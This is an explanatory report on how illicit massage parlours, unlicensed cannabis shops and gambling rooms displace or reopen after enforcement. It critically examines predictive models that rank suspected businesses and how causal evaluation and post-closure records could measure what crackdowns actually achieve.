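# Displacement and Network Disruption after Crackdowns on Illicit Businesses, and What Causal Evaluation Can Tell Predictive Policing

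## What happens when an illicit business is closed

An illicit business is a storefront or firm that earns money from unlawful sales, often behind a lawful trade. Police, health inspectors and licensing offices routinely close such businesses, sometimes singly after a neighbour complains and sometimes in a crackdown, a concentrated increase in enforcement against chosen places, firms or people. A closure does not always end the trade, because owners may reopen, move or hand over to somebody else. Criminologists call it displacement when enforcement causes unlawful activity to move to another place, time, method, product or operator. The subject has become more pressing with predictive policing, the use of statistical models to decide where police and inspectors go. Researchers have built models that rank massage parlours by how closely they resemble parlours already known to sell sex. The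 rankings do not show whether visiting the top-ranked parlour will reduce the trade. Finding that out requires causal evaluation, which measures what an action changes.

### One address in San Francisco

In May 2019 a masseuse at Empire Massage, on O'Farrell Street in San Francisco, offered an undercover police officer sex for money. Two months later the city's health department revoked the parlour's permit. The owner then registered a new business, Empire Relaxation Spa, at the same address and kept operating without a permit. A health department decoy was offered a massage there in February 2020, and the department notified the landlords. The chronology in the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down brothel fronting as a massage parlor* (2026) next lists a customer's report of sexual battery in April 2024. In 2025 the city sent another decoy, found 15 violations, imposed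 penalties, sent another undercover officer and, in July, sued. The spa closed that month. The settlement bars the owner from working in California's massage trade and the landlords from renting the premises to a massage business, both for ten years. Together they paid $275,000.

Staff were still selling sex at the same address six years after the 2019 revocation. By the usual tally, the revocation was a success because one illicit parlour lost its permit.

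Reopening under a new name is only one possible outcome. The parlour could have stayed shut in 2019. It could have moved across the city line, out of reach of San Francisco's inspectors, or given up the storefront and taken bookings online for rented flats. The owner could also have quit and left the customers to a rival two streets away, leaving the neighbourhood with one fewer operator but about as much commercial sex as before. Even the 2025 settlement, by far the strongest of the city's measures, binds only one owner and one building.

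An illicit business can move very quickly. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Miyeon Choi* (2024), a criminal complaint whose allegations were untested in court when it was filed, a federal agent describes two spas in Passaic, New Jersey, that appeared to have closed in the spring of 2024. When an undercover officer called the number that one of them advertised, a woman told him the business was operating elsewhere and texted him the address of a spa in Paterson, with opening hours, parking directions and the names of seven women. Calling the second spa's number led to the same referral. The agent gives no cause for either closure, and a business may move for cheaper rent as well as to escape the police, so the complaint is evidence of how a business moves but not of displacement.

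### The trades and the tools

Most of the research is on massage parlours. An illicit massage business is a registered massage or spa business that earns part of its revenue from commercial sex, which may or may not involve trafficking. Nobody knows how many there are. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Shomali, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate of 9,000 across the United States, while the New Jersey State Commission of Investigation's *An Inquiry into Human Trafficking Activity* (2024) gives a figure of more than 13,000 for 2022.

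Unlicensed cannabis shops are a newer case. After New York State legalised recreational use, sellers opened shops without waiting for licences. By mid-2024, officials estimated that New York City had about 2,900 unlicensed shops, compared with about 60 licensed dispensaries (Fortune, 2024). Illegal gambling rooms, typically behind a café or shop, similarly have a fixed address, a lawful front and regular customers. Shomali and colleagues say their detection method could also work on cannabis shops and gambling operations.

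Raids and arrests remain the most common response to illicit massage businesses. For *Explaining the Use of Traditional Law Enforcement Responses to Human Trafficking Concerns* (2022), de Vries and Farrell interviewed 44 police officers, prosecutors and partner agencies in Massachusetts, Washington State and Texas. In over 90 percent of the interviews, participants described vice tactics such as undercover visits, large-scale arrests and stings on customers. In one countywide investigation, police in Prince George's County, Maryland, reported 46 arrests and 11 closures, according to CBS News' *Crackdown on massage parlors in Prince George's County leads to 46 arrests*. Police may arrest trafficking victims in such operations, a harm that several of de Vries and Farrell's interviewees acknowledged.

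Authorities can act against an illicit massage parlour through its licence. New Jersey's massage board can revoke a business's registration only for false statements in the application or for unlicensed staff, even where police have found other crimes on the premises. Some towns have therefore written stricter rules. Edison charges $5,000 for a licence, forbids locked outside doors during opening hours and can close a parlour at once if inspectors find an unlicensed therapist at work. Since tightening its ordinance in 2022, the town has shut about 19 parlours and stopped another from reopening, according to the New Jersey State Commission of Investigation. But licence action targets the registered owner, who may not be the real owner. The Commission also found people who registered spas on behalf of hidden owners, and a licensed therapist whose name appeared in the records of at least 29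 massage businesses across the country. Authorities can also use safety codes. KIRO 7's *Eight massage businesses in Everett were condemned for safety and illegal activity* (2026) reports that Everett, Washington, did so after a round of inspections.

In the spring of 2024, New York City gained the power to close illicit shops by padlocking their premises. A year later, the New York City Mayor's Office (2025) reported nearly 1,400 closed shops and more than $95 million in seized goods.

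Cities can also act against the landlord. They can ask a court for a nuisance abatement order, a civil injunction against a property that harbours crime, or sue the landowner directly, which one officer described to de Vries and Farrell as "suing the dirt". New York went further with illegal cannabis shops. Engquist (2026), in *After cannabis crackdown, landlords cope with padlocked stores*, lists city fines of $5,000 for a first offence and $10,000 for each later one, a state duty to begin eviction within five days of notice, state fines of triple the rent, and liens on the property. He thinks it is absurd in most cases to suppose that landlords knew what their tenants would do. Prosecutors who spoke to de Vries and Farrell about massage parlours, however, suspected that many owners look away as long as the rent arrives. Each view may be right for its own trade. In either case the landlord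 chooses the next tenant, and in 2025 New York City began working with owners to reopen sealed shops for legal uses.

### Forms of displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police, lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and offence. Target suits burglary better than a shop whose customers come by choice. For illicit businesses the useful list is slightly different:

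| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A parlour closes and its owner opens another two towns away. |
| Time | A gambling room that police visit in the evening starts dealing after midnight. |
| Method | A cannabis seller loses the storefront and takes orders by text for courier delivery. |
| Product | A cannabis shop reopens and sells untaxed cigarettes from under the counter. |
| Operator | Police arrest a parlour's owner, and the manager takes over the lease and the customers. |

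Criminologists disagree about whether the last row, a change of operator, counts as displacement. The Center calls it "replacement" and reserves "displacement" for offenders who adapt to carry on. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) uses a definition that includes a change of offender. The difference matters to a prosecutor because the defendant has stopped offending, but a city that wants less unlawful trade gains little if a new operator serves the same customers in the same rooms.

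A crackdown can reduce harm even when it displaces the activity. The Center calls displacement benign when the displaced activity does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. A parlour that moves from a shopping street into a private flat may please the neighbours but make its workers harder to reach, so whether the move is benign can depend on which harms are measured.

Sometimes enforcement instead reduces unlawful activity at nearby places that were not targeted, an effect called diffusion of benefits. For example, inspectors padlock two cannabis shops on a street, and a third that they have not visited stops selling.

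A more ambitious goal is network disruption, a lasting loss of a criminal network's ability to operate after some of its people, sites or links are removed. One officer told de Vries and Farrell about several parlours with no visible connection whose owners and employees paid into a single account, which had 151 signature cards and received $17 million in two years. Seizing the account and prosecuting whoever controlled it might cripple all the parlours without a raid, whereas closing one parlour would remove only that storefront. De Vries and Farrell found that such long financial inquiries were uncommon, partly because many local agencies have no financial investigators.

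### Is it illicit, and what will change?

A model's risk score ranks businesses by how closely they resemble known illicit ones, which helps predict whether a business is illicit. Before spending money on enforcement, an agency also needs to know what acting against a business would change. The businesses with the highest scores may not be the ones where enforcement would have the most effect.

Suppose one parlour has a 90 percent chance of being illicit and belongs to a chain that can reopen it within two weeks. Another has a 60 percent chance, and its only owner has put her savings into the lease and would not start again. Inspectors who rank parlours by their chance of being illicit would visit the chain's parlour first. Over the following year, the expected closure from that visit is less than two weeks, compared with about 31 weeks from a visit to the other parlour.

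Shomali and colleagues score parlours from anonymised phone-location data. Their basic planning problem is to choose inspections that find as many illicit businesses as possible within a budget. It assumes that stopping any one of them brings the same benefit, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Their framework can also take unequal benefits, but someone has to estimate those benefits, and the probability that a business is illicit contains no information about them. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025), a statistical paper on forecasting crime, likewise argues that over-reliance on purely predictive methods leaves police uninformed about the knock-on effects of their interventions, including displacement.

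To estimate the benefit of enforcement, one has to estimate what would have happened without it, because this counterfactual cannot be observed. Heyrick Research, a nonprofit that tracks illicit massage businesses, found nearly 60 percent fewer of them in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, after the city passed a licensing ordinance in November 2018. Some of those parlours would have closed anyway, as small businesses do. But Heyrick's national count rose by about 38 percent between 2019 and 2022, so a general decline in the trade is an unlikely explanation, and the ordinance probably had some effect. Some of the missing parlours may have reopened outside the city limits, but a count inside Cedar Rapids does not show how many.

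The direct effect of enforcement is the change it causes at the places or firms it targets. A spillover is a change it causes at other places or firms. The net effect is the sum of the direct effect and all spillovers.

Suppose a city closes ten parlours. A year later seven are still shut, but one of those would have failed anyway, so the direct effect is six fewer parlours. The next town has four more than it would otherwise have had, and one owner in the city who was never inspected has quit out of fear. The net effect is three fewer parlours, though the city would probably report ten closures. Carvalho and Guerra point out that ignoring displacement overstates the total effect, while ignoring diffusion understates it.

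### Why a trade moves or gives up

Theory only partly supports the assumption, held by many officers and residents, that a closed business will reopen elsewhere. Moving requires a deposit on a new lease, fitting-out, a new permit or someone willing to lend a name for it, and weeks without income. An operator will move only if the new site seems likely to earn back these costs, and good sites are limited. De Vries and Davies (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Street Network Configurations*, found that illicit massage businesses tend to be on quiet streets close to busy ones. Other work that Shomali and colleagues review links the clusters in New York City to customers in prosperous business districts, and those in Los Angeles County to the supply of workers in immigrant neighbourhoods. An operator who loses such a site may not find another as good, or a landlord willing to take the risk.

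Some operators, though, can move with almost no difficulty. A chain that already runs a second spa with spare rooms can redirect its customers with a text message, as the Passaic spas allegedly did. Uneven enforcement also makes moving easier. Peddie, Ostadan and Morillo (2026), in *Why hasn't Islip Town done more to crack down on sex spas?*, reported that authorities on Long Island, New York, raided more than 250 spas in five years, only three of them in the town of Islip. Operators in neighbouring towns probably noticed the difference, but it does not prove that anyone moved because of it.

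What happens after a closure also depends on the trade. Cannabis is easy to transport, so an operator who still has stock and a customer list can switch to couriers and lose little more than the storefront. Massage and gambling businesses both need a room. A massage business also needs a worker there, and a gambling business needs enough regular players to fill the room, although some players will accept gambling online instead.

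Research on policing in general is fairly reassuring about displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* treats it as the exception, with diffusion of benefits at least as likely. In Fortaleza, Brazil, Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 surprise roadblocks and found that violent crime fell by 35 percent on average, with no sign that it had moved to blocks within 1.5 kilometres. But a robber who avoids a roadblock, unlike many illicit businesses, has no lease or regular customers to keep. A 1990 review, summarised by Carvalho and Guerra, may be a better guide to illicit businesses. It covered eighteen case studies of crackdowns on prostitution, drug dealing, drunk driving and other offences, and found displacement in four. All four concerned drug trafficking, where buyers and sellers have strong reasons to find each other again.

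People who work to close massage parlours are more pessimistic. In about 45 percent of de Vries and Farrell's interviews, someone described a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which another parlour opens soon after one shuts. One prosecutor saw nothing to stop an owner from opening elsewhere and waiting for the next shutdown. *Hundreds of Long Island massage spas sell sex* (Peddie, Ostadan and Morillo, 2026) reports that police had raided 85 of nearly 240 spas more than once. Such experience deserves weight, but it is biased because many officers stop watching a parlour once it has shut and so seldom hear about owners who don't reopen.

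## How models rank suspected businesses

An agency cannot inspect every massage business in its area, because one investigation may need surveillance, undercover visits and extensive casework. Many agencies instead wait for complaints and tips, which Shomali and colleagues think is close to choosing at random. Their model, published in February 2026, ranks businesses by mobile phone movements. Most other models use what customers write online.

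### The inspection problem

Shomali and colleagues start from a budget. Let $X_i$ equal 1 if the agency inspects business $i$ and 0 if it does not. Let $c_i$ be the cost of that inspection and $B$ the total the agency can spend. The model supplies $\hat{\delta}_i$, an estimate of the probability that business $i$ is illicit, and the agency then solves

$$\max \sum_i \hat{\delta}_i X_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i X_i \le B .$$

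The sum on the left is the number of illicit businesses the agency can expect to find. When every inspection costs the same, the solution is to sort the businesses by estimated probability and work down the list until the money runs out.

The sum has no term for the benefit of each closure, so every closure counts equally. An agency that adds such a term will still need the probabilities.

### The data

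Advan, a commercial data firm, compiles location signals from phones into weekly summaries for individual business premises. Each summary gives the number of visits in every hour of the week, how long visits lasted, in broad bands, and the small census areas where visitors live. The summaries do not identify visitors, though Shomali and colleagues acknowledge that the data raise privacy concerns.

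The researchers kept businesses in the contiguous United States that fall under "other personal care services" in the official industry codes, have "massage" or "spa" in their names, and operated continuously from the start of 2024. This gave them 19,567 businesses and 891,776 business-weeks (one business observed for one week).

The researchers identified illicit businesses using a website that carries advertisements for escorts and other adult services. If a massage business's phone number appeared in an advertisement, they counted the business as illicit in the weeks when the advertisement ran. They matched 920 businesses, which advertised in 18,903 business-weeks and did not advertise in another 23,234. They left those 23,234 business-weeks out of the training data because nobody could tell what the businesses were selling then. The other 18,647 businesses never appeared on the site.

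The researchers calculated 28 features from the weekly records. The last column of the table gives each feature group's share of importance, which they measured by shuffling a feature's values and recording how far the model's accuracy fell.

| Group | Features | What they measure | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of trade | 5 | How much weekly visits vary over the year | 36.4% |
| Location context | 2 | Land area of the surrounding census area; how the county votes | 34.8% |
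| Time of visits | 8 | Shares of visits in six four-hour windows, at weekends, and on Friday and Saturday | 13.3% |
| Length of visits | 3 | Shares under 5 minutes, from 5 to 60 minutes, and over an hour | 9.4% |
| Spread of visits | 3 | Whether visits bunch into a few hours or days | 2.4% |
| Volume | 1 | Number of visits in the week | 2.0% |
| Distance | 6 | Shares of visitors from six distance bands | 1.6% |

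One of the steadiness features is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of weekly visits divided by their average. A parlour that averages 40 visits a week has a coefficient of 0.1 if the standard deviation is 4, and 0.5 if it is 20. Compared with low-scoring businesses, high-scoring ones had steadier trade, more evening visits, fewer visits of over an hour and more visitors from within two miles. Shomali and colleagues think this fits a trade that depends on regular customers and word of mouth.

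### Learning without lawful examples

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both illicit and lawful businesses, but the researchers had no confirmed lawful ones. A parlour missing from one advertising site may be lawful, or it may be illicit and find its customers in other ways. If the researchers had labelled every missing parlour as lawful, the classifier would have learned to distinguish parlours that advertise on the site from those that don't.

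Positive-unlabeled learning methods handle this situation by using a set of confirmed positive cases and a pool of unlabeled cases that may be positive or negative. Shomali and colleagues used a version called bagging. They took the advertising weeks as positives, then drew an equal number of weeks at random from businesses that had never advertised and provisionally treated those as lawful. They trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees whose predictions are averaged, to separate the two groups, and used it to score every business-week. They did this 50 times, with a new random draw each time, and averaged the scores.

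The method averages scores over 50 forests so that illicit businesses hidden among the unlabelled ones can still rank high. A given unlabelled week has about a one in 45 chance of entering any one draw, so most of the forests score it without having trained on it as a lawful example. If it resembles the advertising weeks, it gets a high score. The method assumes that most of each draw is lawful, but this is uncertain because nobody knows how many of these 19,567 businesses are illicit.

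A further condition has to hold before resemblance to advertisers can stand in for illicitness. Let $c$ be the chance that an illicit business advertises on the site. If $c$ is the same for all illicit businesses, then

$$P(\text{advertises} \mid \text{features}) = c \times P(\text{illicit} \mid \text{features}),$$

and ranking businesses by the left side gives the same order as ranking them by the probability on the right. Elkan and Noto, whose 2008 work Shomali and colleagues build on, showed this. But $c$ is unlikely to be constant. Suppose two parlours each have a 60 percent chance of being illicit. Illicit parlours of the first sort advertise half the time, and those of the second sort, which rely on regulars, advertise one time in twenty. The chance of being an advertiser is then 30 percent for one parlour and 3 percent for the other, and a model trained on advertisers will rank them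 far apart.

### Why the accuracy figures differ

Shomali and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen illicit case scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For their main test, they hid a fifth of the advertising weeks in the unlabelled pool, trained the model on the rest and checked the hidden weeks' scores. The AUC was 0.973. The model recovered 86.5 percent of the hidden weeks at a cut-off of 0.5 and 37.4 percent at 0.7.

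They also held out whole businesses, dividing the known illicit ones into five groups. For each group, they trained on the other four and ranked its roughly 170 businesses against some 16,000 that had never advertised. They scored each business by its highest weekly score. The AUC fell to 0.826.

Much of the gap probably arises because the hidden weeks came from businesses that also had weeks in the training data. A parlour that advertised for 30 weeks would have had about 24 of them in training and six hidden. The five steadiness features and the two location features have the same value in every week for a given business, and together they account for 71 percent of the importance. A forest can therefore identify a particular parlour by its exact coefficient of variation and the exact size of its census area, even if it has learned nothing that applies to illicit parlours in general. Shomali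 and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it follows from how they defined the features. The tests also differ in other ways. For instance, taking the highest weekly score gives a lawful business a year of chances to look suspicious. For an agency that wants to find parlours it does not already know about, 0.826 is the relevant figure.

The same doubt applies to the location features. They account for over a third of the importance, yet high-scoring and low-scoring weeks hardly differ on them. Shomali and colleagues suggest that location adjusts the meaning of the other features, since the same pattern of visits may mean different things in a suburb and an entertainment district. That is possible, but the result would look much the same if the forests were using location to identify individual addresses. Measuring importance on held-out businesses would help distinguish the two explanations.

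Using the highest weekly score made a large difference. The AUC was 0.701 with the average weekly score and 0.527, barely better than chance, with the lowest. Most illicit parlours must therefore have had at least one week in which they looked ordinary.

### What the top of the list contains

When all records of the test businesses were kept out of training, the top 10 percent of the ranking contained 52.8 percent of the known illicit businesses. The top 1 percent contained 17.0 percent, and the top 20 percent 68.2 percent. The claimed 5.3-fold improvement compares the 52.8 percent with the 10 percent that inspecting a random tenth of businesses would be expected to find.

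The figure measures how many known illicit businesses rank near the top, but an inspector will also want to know how many of the businesses near the top are illicit. The top tenth of the whole sample would be about 1,960 businesses and, at the tested rate, would include about 490 of the 920 advertisers. An agency could find those advertisers without a model by matching phone numbers, so the model is useful to the extent that the other 1,470 or so, which never advertised on the site, are illicit. The study includes no inspections to show how many are. Shomali and colleagues call their coverage figures conservative because hidden illicit businesses will also take up places near the top, but that holds only if the hidden businesses resemble advertisers.

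The ranking is also national, but a police department chooses among the businesses in its own city. Some of the model's performance may come from distinguishing between types of places, which would do little to help inspectors who work in only one.

The formula for choosing inspections needs probabilities, which the scores probably are not. Shomali and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, meaning that about 60 percent of businesses with a score of 0.6 should be illicit, but they report no test of this and could hardly run one without confirmed lawful businesses. They trained each forest on equal numbers of illicit and supposedly lawful weeks, which inflates the scores if illicit businesses are a minority. Never-advertising weeks scored 0.307 on average, so if the scores were probabilities, nearly a third of those weeks would be illicit.

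Calibration matters only when inspections differ in cost, because otherwise only the order counts. Suppose one inspection costs $2,000 and the business scores 0.8, while two others cost $1,000 each and the businesses score 0.45. With $2,000 to spend, the formula selects the two cheaper inspections, since their scores add up to 0.9. If only one business in twenty is illicit, correcting for the balanced training means multiplying the odds by 1/19. The score of 0.8 then becomes a probability of about 17 percent and each 0.45 becomes about 4 percent, so the expensive inspection is about twice as likely to find an illicit business as the other two together.

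### What the labels leave out

Shomali and colleagues present phone data as a way to find parlours that do not advertise online. But every illicit parlour in their tests had advertised online, so the tests cannot show whether the model finds those that do not. The researchers acknowledge that the patterns they found may be specific to businesses that advertise, and that third parties may post some advertisements without the business's knowledge.

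The labels also cannot separate trafficking from voluntary sex work. *Unmasking Human Trafficking Risk in Commercial Sex Supply Chains with Machine Learning* notes that online sex advertisements reveal nothing about whether the worker consents. Shomali and colleagues say that their model identifies only commercial sex. Police looking for trafficking victims would need other evidence to rank the parlours on the list.

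### What the phones record

Advan counts a visit when a phone appears within the outline of the premises, with no minimum stay. It says this is partly because unfiltered counts track the revenue of listed companies better. At massage parlours, 75.8 percent of visits in high-scoring business-weeks lasted under five minutes, compared with 65.9 percent in low-scoring ones. A therapeutic massage usually takes 30 to 90 minutes, so most recorded visits in both groups are very unlikely to be massages.

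Shomali and colleagues suggest that the short visits may come from would-be customers looking the place over, managers checking in or people dropping things off. The visits seem at least as likely to come from passers-by and customers of the shop next door. If most of them do, the steady numbers, evening peak and nearby homes may reflect the street more than the parlour, and a lawful tenant who took over the premises might inherit part of the previous tenant's score.

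The longer visits are better evidence. Among visits of more than five minutes, about a third lasted over an hour at high-scoring businesses, compared with nearly two-thirds at low-scoring ones. Phones passing by do not easily explain that difference, but day spas might explain some of it, because they are also in the sample and their customers tend to stay a long time.

### A sample without closures

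The researchers included only businesses that operated continuously throughout 2024, which excluded any that opened or shut that year. If police closed a parlour in June and its owner opened another in the next town in July, neither would be in the sample. The data therefore cannot show closures, reopenings or moves, or how a parlour's score changes after a raid.

The restriction also weakens the model where displacement is most likely. The model's most important features describe how steady trade has been over many weeks, and a parlour that opened two weeks ago has no such history. An owner who moves after a raid would have almost no record at the new address. It is unknown whether the model could score new businesses on the remaining features.

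A related claim is that phone data are hard to manipulate. Operators can delete an advertisement or solicit flattering reviews, but they cannot easily change when their customers come without losing some of them. The argument is plausible, but Shomali and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it. Their data cover a single year, so they could not observe operators adapting.

### Reviews, phone numbers and opening hours

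Most earlier detection work uses text. In *Identifying online risk markers of hard-to-observe crimes through semi-inductive triangulation*, De Vries and Radford (2022) took key words from interviews with people who work on trafficking, then used a computer to search reviews on a site for sex buyers for terms that appear in similar contexts. They produced a list of warning signs, such as the rotation of workers between parlours, but did not use the list to score individual reviews.

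*Detecting Human Trafficking* (Li, Tobey and colleagues, 2023) scored suspected businesses using Yelp reviews. Most Yelp reviewers are ordinary customers, but some suspicious reviews come from men pleased with what they bought and others from customers who left in alarm. Three readers voted on the labels. The researchers then built a list of 169 suggestive words and phrases, each with a weight of 1 or 2. They also trained other models on numerical representations of the whole text, which can pick up hints that contain none of the listed words.

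The test set contained 2,628 California reviews, 128 of which the readers had judged illicit. The simplest word-list model found 27 percent of the illicit reviews, and 71 percent of the reviews it flagged were illicit. One of the whole-text models found 64 percent, but only 28 percent of its flags were right. The best combination found 47 percent, and 86 percent of its flags were right. These rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the test reviews all came from businesses that also had several recent reviews on Rubmaps, a site where buyers rate illicit parlours. About one test review in twenty was illicit. If only one in a hundred were, and the best combination made errors at the same rates, only about half of its flags would be right.

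Li and colleagues also show how much a label depends on its source. In Florida, they found 108 businesses that were listed on Rubmaps but had no illicit review on Yelp, and 42 that had an illicit Yelp review but were not listed on Rubmaps.

In *Interpretable models for the automated detection of human trafficking*, Tobey, Li and colleagues (2022) present a scorecard for whole businesses that an inspector can add up by hand. They studied 9,473 massage businesses in Florida and Texas and labelled 403 as illicit, using licensing penalties and Rubmaps reviews. Every business starts at minus 3. It gains 3 points if its phone number appears in a sex advertisement, and 1 point for each of six other signs, including a high share of male reviewers, suspicious words in reviews and a name with certain themes, one of which the researchers call "Asian". It loses a point if Yelp lists it as a spa, if its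 lowest rating is five stars, or if few non-white people live in the area. Using the "Asian" name theme and the area's racial makeup to score businesses would raise civil rights concerns.

The total $s$ converts to a probability by $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A spa whose number appears in a sex advertisement, and which has no other sign, scores minus 1, which gives 26.9 percent. In the training data, 25.8 percent of businesses with that score carried the illicit label, so the scorecard was well calibrated there. But the researchers had removed lawful businesses until illicit ones made up a fifth of that data. In the full set, where about 4 percent of businesses were illicit, the observed rates were lower at each score. Balanced training probably inflates the phone model's probabilities in the same way, but here the researchers could measure the inflation.

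The scorecard's AUC was 0.842, close to the phone model's 0.826, but the two studies used different businesses and labels, so the figures don't show which model ranks better. Shomali and colleagues use the scorecard's strongest item, the phone match, as their label, so their model could not include it as a predictor.

Errors in the labels affect the scorecard too. Tobey and colleagues counted any administrative order as a sign of an illicit business, whatever the misconduct, reasoning that investigators often see serious crime behind minor violations. Of the 11 labelled businesses with the lowest scores, five had the label only because the owner had surrendered a licence for an undisclosed reason. The six highest-scoring unlabelled businesses all had phone numbers that matched sex advertisements, and five were still advertising.

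Simpler signs, such as opening hours, may work quite well. In a preliminary look at another set of phone-location data, Tobey and colleagues found that over 30 percent of businesses open past 11 p.m. were labeled illicit, compared with less than 6 percent of those that closed earlier. The data had many missing values and covered only some of the businesses on Yelp. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning for Tangible Effects*, Ouyang (2023) classified businesses from their Google reviews with about 80 percent accuracy. A second model, which used only whether a business was open late and whether it was open seven days a week, produced more false alarms. Shomali and colleagues compare their ranking only with random choice, so it is unclear how much the phone data add to a rule based on opening hours.

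### Models that link businesses together

*Detecting Illicit Massage Businesses by Leveraging Graph Machine Learning*, which Garg, Özaltın and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, uses the connections between parlours. Its model links businesses to their Yelp reviews and the reviews to the people who wrote them, so if one person reviews two parlours, information about one can affect the score of the other. The clearest gain was in Colorado, where the model found 18 percentage points more of the illicit businesses than a standard method did. That is a gain of three businesses, since the Colorado test contained 17 illicit ones. To keep the network well connected, the researchers chose the lawful businesses with the most reviews, and telling these from illicit parlours is probably easier than the real task.

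Varadarajan, Ray and Albert (2026), in *IMBWatch*, built weekly networks of parlours, phone numbers, addresses and staff aliases. In their results table, they report 88.3 percent accuracy for their model and 80.5 percent for a standard network model. In the text, however, they report 95.75 percent for the same standard model, which would make it more accurate than theirs. Until they reconcile the figures, these results are not a reason to prefer *IMBWatch*.

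The labels are the larger problem. Varadarajan and colleagues trained the model on news accounts of police raids, with each parlour marked "raided" or "not raided" and the owner's ethnicity among the features. A parlour that sells sex but has never been raided counts as a negative example, and parlours in districts that police visit often are more likely to count as positive ones. The model therefore learns, at least in part, where police have already gone. If police used its scores to plan raids, reports of those raids would become new labels, creating a feedback loop in which enforcement produces the data that justify more of the same enforcement.

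## Recording what happens after a closure

To learn what a raid achieved, someone has to return to the address months later and record what is there, which agencies seldom do. When New York City Council members questioned the city's sheriff in September 2024 about the thousand or more cannabis shops his deputies had closed, he could not say how many had since reopened or moved, according to Huffman's *NYC Sheriff Short on Illicit Shop Enforcement Details*.

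### What to write down

An evaluator first has to choose what to follow, because a closure can affect the address, the registered business, the owner and the trade differently. When San Francisco revoked Empire Massage's permit in 2019, the registered business ended, but the owner, the address and the trade carried on. In the Bronx, by contrast, Fordham (2025) reported that an ice cream and waffle bar was about to open in a Lydig Avenue shop that the city had shut for selling cannabis. This would count as a reopening in a record of occupied premises and as a success in a record of cannabis sales at the address. Neither record would show whether the old tenant was selling somewhere else.

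The safest record has one line for every visit to every address, including visits that find nothing. Each line gives the date, whether the premises are open, the trading name, the registered owner, whoever seems to be in charge, the phone number, what is on sale and the price. At least one line should date from before the closure, as a baseline.

Reopening counts are hard to interpret when officers revisit only some of the closed addresses. Suppose a city closes 100 parlours, and a year later officers have gone back to 40 of them and found 10 selling sex again. The city can accurately report 10 known reopenings in 100 closures, but the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 70 because nobody has checked the other 60. The 25 percent rate among the checked parlours is probably too high for the whole group, since officers tend to go back where somebody has complained. If the city had instead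 chosen the 40 at random and found 10 reopened, it could estimate, at the same cost, that about 25 percent of all the closed parlours had reopened, give or take 10 percentage points.

Workers and customers are harder to follow than premises, and a list of workers' movements could expose them to arrest. Prices can provide some of the missing information. If closures make a trade scarcer and as many customers still want it, prices at the surviving businesses should rise. If the trade has moved nearby, they should hardly change. A rise is ambiguous, because sellers may also charge more to cover a greater risk of being caught, but flat prices after dozens of closures would suggest that the closures had not made the trade scarcer.

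### What each source misses

Most evaluators will have to piece the record together from documents that other people made for other purposes.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Registered owner, address, licensed staff | Hidden owners, unlicensed staff, businesses that never applied |
| Leases and evictions | Who holds the premises | Informal handovers; the date when trade really stopped |
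| Company records | When a company formed or dissolved, and its named officers | The person behind a borrowed name |
| Advertisements | Phone numbers, areas, sometimes prices | Sellers who rely on regulars |
| Customer reviews | What buyers say they bought, from whom and for how much | Places with few reviewers |
| Police records | Raids, arrests, complaints | Whatever police did not look for |
| Undercover visits | What was on offer that day | Other days, and operators who spotted the visitor |

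A complete licence file can still omit workers. Heyrick's *Factors of Successful Massage Ordinances* (2021) notes that the California Massage Therapy Council advises cities to keep lists of everyone who works at a massage business, because unlicensed masseuses sometimes tell inspectors that they are cleaners, cooks or receptionists. Shops that can open without a permit have no licence file. *Online Methods for Locating Medical Marijuana Dispensaries* reports that Los Angeles County had no comprehensive list of its dispensaries, partly because some of them operated without business licences.

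A lease can continue long after a shop has stopped trading. After New York padlocked cannabis shops, tenants often refused to hand back the keys, and Engquist describes a landlord who had to go to trial to evict one. But a tenant who keeps paying rent on a shop he cannot enter probably hopes to use it again. Gothamist's *NYC cracked down on illegal weed bodegas* (2024) describes a Lower East Side landlord who had three tenants in padlocked shops in September 2024. He released one from the lease, and the other two kept paying rent.

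In company records, an owner who abandons one company and forms another will look like two unrelated people, so an evaluator needs something else to connect them. New York's sheriff, Anthony Miranda, blamed his trouble collecting fines on "often untraceable LLCs" (limited liability companies) that had gone out of business. Phone numbers are often the best link. Heyrick found that traffickers who run Chinese-owned parlours tend to keep the same number for years, because their accounts on the messaging service WeChat depend on it.

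Online listings can miss businesses that are still open and include ones that have closed. When the advertising site Backpage shut down in April 2018, many similar sites took its place, so a count of Backpage advertisements alone would have fallen to zero even if no parlour had closed. For *Locating Medical and Recreational Cannabis Outlets for Research Purposes*, observers visited 531 cannabis outlets in Los Angeles County that seemed to be open according to their online listings. Of these, 80 (15 percent) had clearly closed, and observers saw no sign of any business at another 28.

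Undercover visits come closest to direct observation, and researchers in Chile have similarly used mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers. But each visit is expensive and covers only one day. A masseuse who offers a stranger nothing illicit may offer illicit services to a regular an hour later, so a visit that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something.

### Why arrests measure police work

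San Jose, California, made illicit massage parlours a priority in 2015. It recorded 346 prostitution arrests that year, 64 in 2016, 345 in 2017 and 595 in 2018, according to San José Spotlight's *Was San Jose’s massage parlor crackdown a success?*. Lieutenant Paul Messier of the San Jose police attributed the rise to officers arresting street sellers and their customers from the summer of 2017. He said very few of the arrests involved parlours, which the police usually shut down without arresting anyone. Anyone who took arrests as a measure of prostitution would instead conclude that the crackdown cut it by four-fifths in a year and that it then grew ninefold.

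The problem is easy to write down. If $N$ is the number of offences and $p$ is the share that police record, then the recorded number is

$$R = p \times N .$$

A crackdown is meant to lower $N$, but it also raises $p$ because more officers are looking. Suppose a district has 3,000 offences a year and police record one in ten, or 300. If a crackdown cuts offences to 2,000 and doubles the share recorded, police record 400, a third more than before, even though crime has fallen by a third.

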